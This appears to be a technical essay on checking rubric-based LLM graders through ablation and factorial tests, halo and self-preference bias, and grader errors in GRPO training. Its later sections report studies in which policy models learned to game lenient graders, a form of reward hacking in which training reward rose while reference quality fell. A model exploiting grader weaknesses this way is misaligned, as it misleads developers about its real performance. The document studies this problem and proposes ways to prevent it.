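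| Grader | Isolated and joint verdicts agree | Full matches | Joint verdicts agree with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% → 87.4% | 22% → 34% | 77.3% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% → 90.3% | 34% → 38% | 79.5% → 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% → 88.1% | 36% → 36% | 81.5% → 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% → 83.0% | 8% → 18% | 72.6% → 75.5% |

The method helped the smaller models but not Qwen3-32B. The team suggests this is because Qwen3-32B was already fairly consistent and because met-or-unmet verdicts give a coarser training signal than numerical scores. Qwen3-32B still had room to improve, though, since the trained 14B model ended up more consistent. The 14B model's gain in full matches was only two of the 50 test conversations.

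Gains were much larger on ResearchQA, where full matches rose from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B and from 25% to 42% for Qwen3-32B. They were smaller when the grader reasoned at length before scoring. With long reasoning, full matches for Qwen3-14B on ResearchQA rose only from 22% to 29%, compared with 23% to 52% in the normal mode. Long reasoning often covers several criteria in one paragraph, so the program can't separate the analyses cleanly.

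Greater consistency also doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Qwen3-8B became more consistent, but its joint verdicts agreed less often with those of GPT-4.1, the stronger reference model. Before training, its isolated verdicts had agreed with GPT-4.1 less often (72.9%) than its joint verdicts had (77.3%), and the method pulls the joint verdicts toward the isolated ones. Llama-3.1-8B's isolated verdicts also started with lower agreement, but its joint verdicts improved, so lower isolated agreement before training doesn't always lead to worse joint verdicts. GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, so expert verdicts would be a better reference.

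None of these experiments edited an answer. A grader could become perfectly consistent across rubrics and still give credit every time for a check-up interval that the answer leaves out, so a developer would still need an ablation test after this kind of training.

### Testing in the mode the grader will use

In isolated grading, deleting the check-up interval changes only the answer text in the call about warning symptoms. In joint grading, it can also change what the grader has written before it judges that criterion. The grader might first write that the answer gives no schedule, and it then has that sentence in its context when it gives its verdict on symptoms. A harsh analysis of one criterion could make the next one harsher.

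*Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for graders that handle images as well as text, argues that joint grading in general makes verdicts depend on one another, because a model writes them in one pass and generates each word from the words before it. In its comparisons of two responses, joint grading made a model more likely to prefer the same response on every criterion, even though the prompt told it to judge each criterion independently.

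The interference experiments offer a little evidence about the mechanism. The team measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text, for Qwen3-14B on ten samples. While writing about the second criterion, the model gave 16.8% of its attention to its own analysis of the first before training and 4.8% after. This drop fits the explanation, though attention weights are only a rough guide to what influences an output.

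A test in isolated mode would miss any error that arises this way, so a developer who plans to use joint grading should test in that mode, even if overall accuracy is similar in both. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 83.0% of HealthBench criteria in isolation and 81.5% in joint grading, but its own verdicts in the two modes differed on 11.3% of criteria. A developer who measures an off-target change rate of 7% in one mode therefore learns little about the rate in the other.

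Switching to isolated grading as a precaution does not always help either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that grading each dimension of an essay in a separate call halved the halo effect. But Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compared the two modes for twelve graders that chose between two responses on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness. Separate calls lowered the average macro F1 against human choices by a negligible 0.2 points. When the graders also had to explain their choices, separate calls lowered it by 3.0 points, and all twelve did worse. The task differs from marking a checklist, but the result shows that the effect of the mode can depend on whether the prompt asks for an explanation. An ablation test should therefore ask for explanations only if the grader being tested normally gives them.

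Cost is only a weak reason to prefer joint grading. Isolated grading needs many more calls, but Rao and Callison-Burch report that its cost rises far less than the number of calls.

For a joint grader, the tester should keep the full rubric in the prompt, including criteria the test never targets, and use the same order before and after each edit. Otherwise, changes caused by the order would look like effects of the edit. If the finished system will shuffle the criteria, the tester should instead grade each version of an answer with the criteria in several random orders, and measure the baseline by regrading intact answers in new orders. With Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, that baseline would be about 10%, so if 12% of off-target verdicts changed, the edits would account for only about 2 points.

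The order of the criteria can also help locate the cause of off-target errors. If a grader writes its analyses in sequence, its analysis of the missing content can influence only the criteria that come after the target. In a constructed example, the off-target change rate is 4% for criteria before the target and 12% for those after it. If the gap remains when the target is moved to different positions, the extra 8 points probably come from the grader's own analysis of the target. The comparison works less well for a model that reasons about the whole rubric before writing, because it may have considered the target before analyzing the criteria listed above it.

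## Telling apart halo, surrounding context and correlated criteria

If a grader still credits a criterion after a valid ablation, something other than the required content earned the credit, but the retained verdict doesn't show what. The two graders in Fan and Yoon's deletion test kept 70% and 82% of their awards, and a developer who wanted to fix the graders would need to know why. Making the criterion more precise might help if hints in the text earned the credit, but rewording it would probably do little if a polished style did.

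### Three sources of undeserved credit

The definitions below all concern an answer that lacks the content a criterion requires, but the grader still marks the criterion as met. Each definition specifies the change that would turn the verdict to unmet.

- **Suggestive context** is text in the answer or in the user's question that hints at the missing content without stating it. Removing the hint removes the credit.
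- **Overall quality** is how good the rest of the answer is. Making the rest worse, without touching anything connected to the target criterion, removes the credit. This is the halo effect.
- **Related content** is text that satisfies a different criterion in the rubric. Removing that text removes the credit.

These constructed cases all concern the criterion that the stent reply gives a check-up interval:

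| Source | What the grader receives |
|---|---|
| Suggestive context | The patient writes, "My brother sees his cardiologist every six months. What about me?" The reply explains why check-ups matter but gives no interval. |
| Overall quality | The reply covers symptoms and medication clearly, accurately and kindly, and never mentions check-ups. |
| Related content | Another criterion asks how often to have blood tests. The reply says "Have a blood test every six months" and gives no interval for check-ups. |

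Some text fits two of the definitions. Suppose the rubric also asks who does the check-up, and the reply says "A cardiologist will see you at your regular check-ups". This sentence satisfies that other criterion and also hints at a schedule. Deleting it removes both possible reasons for crediting the interval. The tester can instead shorten it to "You will have regular check-ups", which keeps the hint and drops the cardiologist. If the grader still credits the interval, the hint is enough. The tester can't keep the cardiologist and remove the hint, because saying who does the check-up requires mentioning check-ups.

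A grader may also give credit that doesn't come from anything in the answer. Bagaria and colleagues could predict many of their grader's verdicts from the text of the criteria alone. Some verdicts also vary by chance. A test of the three sources therefore needs a baseline version of the answer that contains none of them.

### Halo in human ratings

Thorndike (1920) described the halo effect in human ratings in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. He discussed a 1915 study of employees at two large industrial corporations, in which ratings of the same man for intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were "very highly correlated and very evenly correlated". The evenness was suspicious because one would expect some of these traits to go together more closely than others. Thorndike inferred that raters thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior, and that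 this feeling influenced their rating of every trait. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites Thorndike and Cooper (1981) as evidence of the halo effect in human rating, which judging each criterion separately is meant to avoid.

But an intelligent employee may really be more skilled than average, so part of the correlation between ratings of the two qualities could be accurate. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error in performance ratings*, call the actual correlations between qualities "true halo" and the effect of a rater's general impression on the ratings of specific qualities "halo rater error". They found no relationship between the two, so we can't estimate much about how much error a rater adds from how closely the qualities are actually correlated.

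Correlated ratings are also a poor guide to true halo. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes that varied widely in how strongly the qualities shown were correlated. The correlations among the ratings changed only a little, and the differences were reliable only between extremely different sets.

Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, found no agreed definition of halo. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, partly because nobody had found a way to separate true halo from illusory halo.

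### Why correlated verdicts don't identify the cause

Two constructed graders show the difficulty. Each grades 100 stent replies for the check-up interval and the medication advice. The replies differ, but the verdicts come out the same:

| | Grader A's replies contain | Grader B's replies contain | Verdicts from either grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | 25 | 45 |
| Interval only | 5 | 25 | 5 |
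| Medication only | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Neither | 45 | 25 | 45 |

Grader A makes no mistakes. The writers of its replies usually included both items or neither. Grader B is right about replies with both items or neither, but it handles the 50 half-complete replies badly. It credits both items in 20 of them, credits neither in another 20, and judges only 10 correctly. For both graders, the correlation between the two verdicts is

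(45 × 45 − 5 × 5) / (50 × 50) = 0.80

The true correlation is also 0.80 in the replies Grader A graded, but 0 in those Grader B graded. Someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell which grader is at fault.

If the experts don't have a halo effect of their own, comparing Grader B's verdicts with theirs would reveal its errors but not explain them. Grader B may give credit for the interval because the medication advice is there, or for both because the reply is well written.

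In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied four graders on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. The graders compared each model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, and Feuer and colleagues conclude that graders fail to distinguish the criteria meaningfully.

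The result is consistent with a strong halo effect, but there are other explanations. The models in the comparison ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 whose answers were probably worse on nearly everything. Such a wide range of ability produces true halo. The grading prompt also linked correctness and conciseness by stating that short answers typically score higher on both.

Another of their results doesn't fit a simple halo effect. If one general impression determined both the criterion scores and the overall verdict, the scores should predict the verdict well. The scores left 26% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, but 87% to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode. A technical fault may account for some of DeepSeek's unexplained variation, because the software could not extract a score from about 13% to 17% of its judgments in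 these runs and recorded them as "no preference".

Feuer and colleagues also had graders judge correctness, conciseness and style in isolation. The scores changed a lot, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. They take this as a sign that scoring everything in one call did not cause the problem. The ranking would also stay the same if some models wrote better answers, so the comparison doesn't separate true halo from halo error.

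### An audit that reversed its own result

*LLM Judges as Raters* made a more careful attempt to remove true halo. Twelve graders scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five skills. Each grader's raw scores for different skills had an average correlation between 0.48 and 0.79. The paper does not count these correlations as evidence of halo, because good writers tend to do well on several skills. It fits a statistical model that estimates each essay's quality, each grader's severity and each skill's difficulty, then correlates the differences between the actual and predicted scores across skills. If a grader scores an essay higher than the model predicts on all five skills, these differences correlate, and the paper treats this as halo.

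The average leftover correlation was 0.264 for the graders and 0.148 for trained human raters. The preregistered plan required a gap of more than 0.10, and the observed gap was 0.116. However, the comparison was weak because the human figure came from English essays scored on different qualities and averaged two groups of raters, one with correlations of 0.00 to 0.07 and the other with 0.26.

The author then had 11 of the graders score the same English essays on the same qualities as the human raters, and fitted one model to all the scores for each essay set:

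| Essay set | Graders, range | Graders, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The direction reversed, and no grader had a higher value than the more halo-prone human on either set. The paper concludes that there is no credible evidence of more halo in graders than in trained humans, but it leaves the question open until someone repeats the matched comparison with a preregistered plan. It also acknowledges that the author ran this check only after seeing the first result.

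The matched comparison that produced the reversal may exaggerate human halo, just as the original comparison may have understated it. The human raters' halo values rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when the model included the graders' scores, although the humans' own scores had not changed. With 11 graders and two humans, the graders' scores probably have the most influence on the estimate of each essay's quality. A human who likes an essay more than the graders do will then seem to overrate it on every skill, which this measure counts as halo.

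In one part of the audit, six of the cheaper graders rescored 125 essays with a separate call for each skill, and the median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The essays were the same, so the change in grading mode caused the drop. But the experiment doesn't explain the remaining 0.16, and it can't show how much credit a good essay earns for content it lacks.

### Extra credit for a grader's own answers

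Checking verdicts against a computer program avoids the need for a statistical model of quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two benchmarks where this is possible. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and the team used 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where each criterion was a test that the code must pass. Twelve models wrote answers and graded one another's. For each grader, the team computed

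self-preference ratio = (false credit rate on its own answers) / (average false credit rate on unrelated models' answers)

The false credit rate is the share of failed criteria that the grader marks as met. A ratio of 1 means the grader does not favor itself.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above 1. The ratios were much larger on the programming problems, at 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader there, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so both error rates in its ratio must be fairly low.

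No criterion mentions who wrote the answer, and a program determined the correct verdicts, so loose wording can't explain the extra credit. A familiar style might instead improve the grader's overall impression, which would be a kind of halo effect. Or the grader may share the writer's blind spots. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem when writing the code, it may misread the problem the same way when grading, and so pass the code.

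Pombal and colleagues considered the simpler possibility that strong models' mistakes are harder for any grader to catch. They grouped the answers by how accurately all 12 graders had judged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. It was zero in the easiest group, possibly because that group contained no GPT-5 answers. The ratio for GPT-oss-120B fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain its extra credit there.

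This control can't rule out shared blind spots, because a mistake that misleads only the model that wrote it barely changes the average over 12 graders. A controlled edit could rule them out. A different model would rewrite the failed code with new variable names, comments and layout, and the tester would rerun the program's tests to confirm that the code still fails the same ones. A shared mistake becomes more likely if the extra credit remains after the rewrite, but if the credit disappears, it was due to style.

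Self-preference also affects grading in medicine, where no program can determine the correct verdicts. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points too high on a 100-point scale, compared with the majority verdict of five other graders and after adjusting for its general leniency. On IFEval, self-preference was slightly higher when the grader judged one criterion per call than when it judged all of them together.

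### Crossing content with quality

None of these studies kept the required content fixed while changing the quality of the rest of the answer. An older experiment by Hu and colleagues came closer. In it, factual contradictions lowered GPT-3.5's grammar scores although the grammar was fine, which shows that an answer can lose points it deserves because of a fault elsewhere. To measure how many points a strong answer gets for content it lacks, a tester needs a factorial design, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another.

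The simplest version has four variants of each answer. The required content is present or absent, and the rest is strong or weak. In a constructed example, a tester makes all four variants of 200 stent replies, and the grader credits the check-up interval at these rates:

| | Strong rest | Weak rest |
|---|---|---|
| Interval present | 96% | 84% |
| Interval absent | 46% | 14% |

An ideal grader would score 100% across the top row and 0% across the bottom. This grader's errors can be read from the differences:

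- **Effect of the content.** Removing the interval lowers the rate by 50 points in strong replies (96 − 46) and by 70 points in weak ones (84 − 14).
- **Undeserved credit from quality.** When the interval is missing, a strong rest adds 32 points (46 − 14).
- **Credit lost to poor quality.** When the interval is present, a weak rest costs 12 points (96 − 84).
- **Interaction.** The content effect is 20 points smaller in strong replies than in weak ones (50 − 70), so the grader checks for the interval less reliably when the reply is good.

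An ordinary ablation test on good replies would produce only the left column. It would show that the grader gives credit for an interval to 46% of replies that lack one, but not that most of this credit depends on the quality of the rest of the reply.

If the tester treats the four groups as independent, the 95% confidence intervals are 24 to 40 for the 32 points and −30 to −10 for the interaction. The interaction is less certain because it combines the errors of all four rates. Its size also depends on the scale. With the interval present in the reply, the rate is already 84% for weak replies, so strengthening the rest of the reply can add at most 16 points.

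Chen and colleagues get around this limit by asking the grader for a score on a fixed scale instead of a verdict, then choosing the cutoff between verdicts themselves. A tester can move the cutoff to see whether the interaction persists, and can compare a lenient grader with a harsh one at equal strictness. At matched strictness, their seven graders kept the same verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits to scientific claims, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. However, a grader may behave differently when asked for a score than when asked for a verdict.

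### Making the rest of the answer worse

To make a weak variant, the tester has to lower the quality of the reply without adding or removing hints about the interval. Cutting the paragraph on follow-up care would make the reply worse, but it would also remove suggestive context. Adding spelling mistakes, jumbling sentences or making the tone curt is safer. To test whether substance matters as well as presentation, the tester can make a second weak variant that is well written but gives wrong advice on an unrelated matter, such as diet.

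These edits can be large, but Chen and colleagues point out that an edit's size doesn't determine whether it changes the correct verdict. A two-word edit may reverse the verdict when rewriting a whole paragraph doesn't. They also note that the same edit can matter for one criterion and not for another. For example, making a reply curt affects its tone but not whether it gives an interval. They therefore had people decide which edits should change the verdict. They also used models from three separate families to write the edits, check them and grade them, so that no model graded its own work.

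Weakening every reply in the same way, such as by adding spelling mistakes, shows how the grader responds to that change but does not support a conclusion about quality in general. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) has a similar limit. Its factorial experiment varied three properties of a grading prompt, with three levels of each, and tested all 27 combinations on 146 assignments. Only one fixed text represented each level, so the paper limits its conclusions to those texts.

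### Adding related content and suggestive context

The same approach extends to the other two sources. For related content, the tester makes variants that keep "Have a blood test every six months" and variants that replace it with neutral text of the same length. This replacement should also change the verdict on the blood-test criterion. For suggestive context, the tester removes general remarks about check-ups from the reply and replaces the patient's question with a neutral one, such as "What should I know about living with a stent?" The correct verdict on the check-up interval is "unmet" in every variant.

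In joint grading, the presence of the blood-test criterion in the prompt could also affect the verdict. The tester can check this by removing the criterion from the rubric and leaving the sentence in the reply. A changed verdict would then point to interference between criteria, because the text of the reply stayed the same.

Suppose the tester removes the interval from every reply and crosses the three sources. The top row of this constructed table repeats the rates from the earlier example:

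| Suggestive context | Related content | Strong rest | Weak rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 46% | 14% |
| Removed | Present | 44% | 13% |
| Present | Removed | 43% | 12% |
| Removed | Removed | 20% | 5% |

In strong replies, removing the suggestive context alone lowers the rate by 2 points, removing the related content alone lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 26. Either source is enough to earn most of the credit, so removing one has little effect while the other remains. The tester therefore has to test every combination of the two sources, because removing them only one at a time would suggest that neither matters much.

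The 5% in the last cell is the baseline, which comes from the wording of the criterion, chance or an unidentified source. The other 41 points of undeserved credit in the top left cell can be divided among the sources in more than one way. Making the rest of the response strong first adds 15 points to the baseline, and including the hints and related content then adds 26. In the opposite order, the hints and related content add 9 points, and the strong rest of the response adds 32. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the sources' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, so a tester should publish the whole table instead of a single percentage for each source.

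The full design uses 16 variants of each answer, half with the required content and half without. Most of the variants with the required content add little, so a tester can keep only the strong and weak ones from the first table, for a total of 10. A tester who can run only four ablated variants should remove the suggestive context and the related content together, and cross that with quality. The four corner cells of the last table show the results of this smaller design. It separates the effect of quality from the effect of text about the topic, but can't show which kind of text led the grader to give credit.

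## Using the results before a grader becomes a reward

A grader that gives credit for a missing check-up interval scores one answer wrongly on a benchmark, but in training it can teach a model to leave the interval out. After an ablation test, a developer therefore has to decide whether the grader is good enough to train with and, if it isn't, what to repair.

### One wrong award in a group of four

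Fan and Yoon train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for rubric rewards. The model writes several answers to one prompt, the grader scores them, and the training program compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage of answer j = (Rⱼ − R̄) / s

Here Rⱼ is the reward of answer j, and R̄ and s are the mean and sample standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

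In a constructed example, the stent rubric has four criteria of equal weight, so each is worth 0.25. The model writes four replies, and the grader gives them 0.75, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.50. The first reply never states an interval, but the grader has credited one. Removing that 0.25 changes every advantage in the group:

| Reply | Reward given | Advantage | Correct reward | Correct advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
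| 1 | 0.75 | +0.87 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.87 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.87 | 0.75 | +1.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.87 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The wrong award makes training reinforce a reply it should discourage, and reinforce the third reply, the best of the four, less than it should. Fan and Yoon state that removing one unsupported award can reverse the sign of an advantage, but they don't report how often this happened in their training.

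A larger group does not protect the model. If eight of 16 replies get 0.75 and eight get 0.50, removing 0.25 from one of the higher-scoring replies moves its advantage from +0.97 to −0.85. Giving the criterion a low weight doesn't help much either, because the formula divides by the spread of the group's rewards. If the rewards were 0.52, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.50, and the wrong award were worth only 0.02, the advantages would be the same as those in the table.

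Unsupported credit does less direct harm when the grader gives it to every reply, because the extra 0.25 raises the mean by the same amount and cancels out. But a reply that gives the interval then earns no more for it than one that omits it, so training no longer encourages the model to include it.

### What happens as training proceeds

Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with each of the two graders from their deletion test. In both runs, training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

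*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures this divergence criterion by criterion. Every 25 training steps, the team collected the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three models on the reference panel rejected. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and evaluated it on 300 prompts in each field.

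| Training grader | Field | False positives before training | Macro F1 against experts | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 0.763 | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 0.745 | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 0.802 | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 0.801 | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

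False positives are criteria that the grader marked as met but the panel's majority did not. The false positive rate appears to be a share of all verdicts, since it adds up to 100% with the rates of false negatives and agreements, so the rate among unmet criteria alone must be higher. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model about a quarter of the available reward, so GPT-4o-mini probably credited around one in seven of the criteria that the answers failed.

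The macro F1 scores come from a separate set of answers marked by experts. The two graders' scores differ by only 4 to 6 points, but by the end of training the exploitation rate was roughly three to four times as high with GPT-4o-mini as with the other grader. Agreement with experts was therefore a poor guide to how differently the two graders would behave as rewards.

The exploitation rate is hard to interpret. The model writes a new answer at each checkpoint, so some criteria become newly credited by chance. The rate can also rise because the model makes fewer real improvements, even if the number of wrong credits stays the same. Both may have happened in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini. The panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training grader's reward kept rising.

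When GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, HealthBench scores graded by GPT-4.1 also rose and then fell, going from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and down to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B supplying the reward, they ended at 0.316. The team ran each configuration only once, but the exploitation rate rose similarly under GPT-4o-mini for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a comparable change with other models. The team trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with Doubao-mini as the grader. Two other graders, Doubao-lite (a lenient relative of the training grader) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then judged about 8,000 physician-written criteria for each model. For the untrained model, Doubao-lite marked a criterion as met and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked it as unmet in 27.5% of cases. After training, the share was between 44.1% and 46.2% across three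 runs.

Some of these disputed credits are probably correct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 balanced F1). The trained model's answers were also about four times as long, and two graders may disagree more about long answers. Still, the increase is consistent with a model that has learned to write answers that its grader's model family credits too readily.

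### Matching the repair to the failure

The pattern of failures in an ablation test suggests what to repair first:

| Test result | Repair to try first |
|---|---|
| Credit survives when vague text on the topic replaces the content | Reword the criterion to name the required fact or action |
| Credit survives when a wrong value replaces the right one | State the right value in the criterion |
| Credit survives when one of two required parts is missing | Split the criterion |
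| Credit survives when nothing on the topic is left | Require quoted evidence, or use a stronger grader |
| Off-target verdicts change only in joint grading | Grade in isolation, or train the grader to ignore the other criteria |

The easiest repair is to reword the criterion, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The tester can check the new wording by grading the same edited answers again. If the verdict now flips after the ablation, the old wording was at least part of the problem.

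Fan and Yoon's training method, MetaRubric, makes such revisions automatically. A model proposes a new wording, and the system accepts it only if agreement with reference verdicts improves by more than two percentage points on 20 held-out cases. A separate review must confirm that the requirement hasn't changed. However, GPT-5.4-mini fills every role, including grader, proposer, reviewer and source of the reference verdicts. If it consistently misreads a criterion, the same mistake could affect all the checks. A developer should take the reference verdicts from people or a different model.

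For compound criteria, the three-model vote in *PReMISE* can find candidates for splitting.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a grading system called RULERS. A model first turns the rubric into a checklist that stays the same for every text. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites passages in support, and a program checks the citations against the text. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples then converts the results to the human scale.

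On student essays graded by GPT-4o, RULERS reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.49 for the best of four other methods. This version of kappa penalizes large score differences more than small ones. But on summaries graded by Llama-3.1-8B, RULERS scored 0.21 and a simpler checklist method scored 0.26. The other methods lacked the final conversion to the human scale in this comparison, although Hong and colleagues report that this step alone does not explain the gains.

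These figures measure agreement on total scores, so they don't show whether RULERS withdraws credit when content is removed. Checking quotations removes credit for invented evidence, but not for irrelevant evidence. A program can confirm that "Schedules differ between regions" occurs in the stent reply, but that sentence doesn't give a check-up interval. Someone still has to judge whether the quoted passage meets the criterion.

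**Separate scores with a cap.** MetaRubric replaces the single verdict with three scores from 0 to 1 and takes the lowest:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Satisfaction measures whether the answer fulfills the requirement, coverage measures whether it contains the required information or action, and support measures whether evidence shows that the requirement is fulfilled. Suppose a reply about a stent says only that regular check-ups matter, and the grader gives it 0.8 for satisfaction, 0 for coverage and 0.3 for support. Averaging the three scores would give 0.37, while taking the minimum gives 0.

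The rule works only if the grader detects the omission when it scores coverage. The same model produces all three scores in one call, so if it wrongly treats the interval as present for one score, it may do so for all three. An ablation test should therefore record the three scores separately, to check whether the coverage score falls when the content is removed.

**Using a stronger grader** is the repair with the most direct support from training, given the difference between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. It also costs more, which is partly why developers still use weak graders. But a grader's reliability depends on more than its size. GPT-OSS-20B had false-positive rates of 5.0% in medicine and 5.7% in science, close to those of GPT-OSS-120B, while Qwen3-30B-A3B had rates of 37.1% and 31.0%.

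### How well MetaRubric's repairs worked

Models trained with MetaRubric did better than models trained with ordinary GRPO and a fixed grader. On PubMedQA, a test on biomedical abstracts, accuracy rose by 6.0 points for Qwen3-4B, 6.8 for Qwen3-8B and 20.4 for Gemma-e2b. On the hard subset of HealthBench, the gains were 2.5 to 3.2 points.

Other versions of GRPO closed most of the gap on PubMedQA. MetaRubric led the best of them by 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. The test has only 500 questions, so the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 2 points. Fan and Yoon trained each configuration with only one random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

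Fan and Yoon's component ablation removes parts of the method rather than parts of an answer. The table also includes scores for the reduced versions, calculated from the drops they report. For MMOral-OPG, a set of questions about dental X-rays, they used a version of Qwen3-4B that can process images.

| Training of the 4B model | HealthBench-Hard | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
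| Ordinary GRPO | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Full MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |
| MetaRubric without the evidence checks | 11.80 | 23.76 |
| MetaRubric with the rubric's wording and weights frozen | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| Retraining with MetaRubric's final rubric | 9.04 | 21.78 |

Removing the evidence checks lowered both scores, so the checks seem to help. But keeping them while freezing the rubric gave lower scores than ordinary GRPO on both tests. Training with the final version of the improved rubric from the start also gave lower scores than ordinary GRPO. Fan and Yoon suggest that the sequence of changes matters because each revision responds to the errors the model is making at that stage. With one seed per row, chance could also explain some of these differences.

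Better benchmark scores do not show whether the repaired grader gives less unsupported credit. Before the repair, GPT-5.4-mini, the grader that MetaRubric uses, kept 69.8% of its awards in the deletion test. Fan and Yoon do not report rerunning the test with the three-score rule and the revised criteria.

### A proposed acceptance rule

The rule below is a proposal, and no study has tested it. It starts by weighting each criterion's award retention by its share of the reward:

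weighted retention = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and rⱼ is its award retention after ablation. For faults with a negative weight, the tester inserts the fault, counts how often the grader misses it, and uses the size of the weight without its sign. A constructed grader for the original stent rubric might give these results:

| Criterion | Weight | Award retention | Weight × retention |
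|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a check-up interval | 1.0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Says to keep taking medication | 1.0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Names warning symptoms | 0.7 | 10% | 0.07 |
| Asks where the patient lives | 0.3 | 60% | 0.18 |

The weighted retention is 0.65/3.0, or 22%. A developer would accept a grader for training only if it met four conditions:

1. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for weighted retention is at most 10%.
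2. No single criterion has a retention above 25%, whatever its weight.
3. The off-target change rate is at most 2 points above the rate from regrading identical text.
4. The grader keeps at least 95% of its awards after control edits.

The second condition exists because a low-weight criterion can decide the advantages when the answers in a group are otherwise equal. The third and fourth exclude graders that avoid unsupported credit by marking too many criteria as unmet. The constructed grader fails the first two conditions. If its retention for the interval and the location were reduced to 10%, the weighted figure would fall to 10%, which would still be too high after allowing for sampling error.

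The thresholds are judgments. Fan and Yoon's two graders would fail them by a wide margin, and both produced a reward that rose as quality fell, but no one has trained with a series of graders whose retention ranges from low to high. A developer with a noisier task might reasonably set looser limits. Developers should set their limits before running the test, so that the results don't influence the choice.

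Many rubrics apply to only one prompt, which leaves too few answers to estimate retention for each criterion. The tester can pool criteria of the same type, such as those that require a number or those that require a question to the patient. Fan and Yoon pool criteria for a similar reason when they adjust weights. Pooled samples must still be fairly large, because if the grader keeps none of 30 awards, the true retention could be about 10%.

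When only a few criteria fail, the developer can leave them out of the reward and have people evaluate responses on them instead. The model then can't earn unsupported credit on those criteria, but training also stops encouraging the behavior they describe.

### Repeating the test on the model in training

A grader that passes before training can fail later, even if the grader is unchanged, because training changes the answers. Training favors whatever earns credit, including kinds of answers that were rare in the original test. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% with the same grader and prompt.

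Scores can drop early in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* retrained its medical models, saving them every 50 steps, and found that the score on physician-written criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. A test run only at the end of training would have caught the drop at least 250 steps too late.

At each checkpoint, the tester should take new answers from the current model, confirm which criteria they meet, and ablate those criteria as before. This tests the grader only on answers that contained the required content. A model that has learned to earn credit without that content will produce answers that already lack it, so the tester should also sample newly credited criteria and have people check the unedited answers for the required content. The tester should test any revised criterion on new answers, since a revision that works on the cases that prompted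 it may not work on others.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a cheaper warning sign that needs no grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the team calculates how much less likely those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. A developer can use the gap to decide when to stop training or investigate, but can't identify from it which criterion failed.

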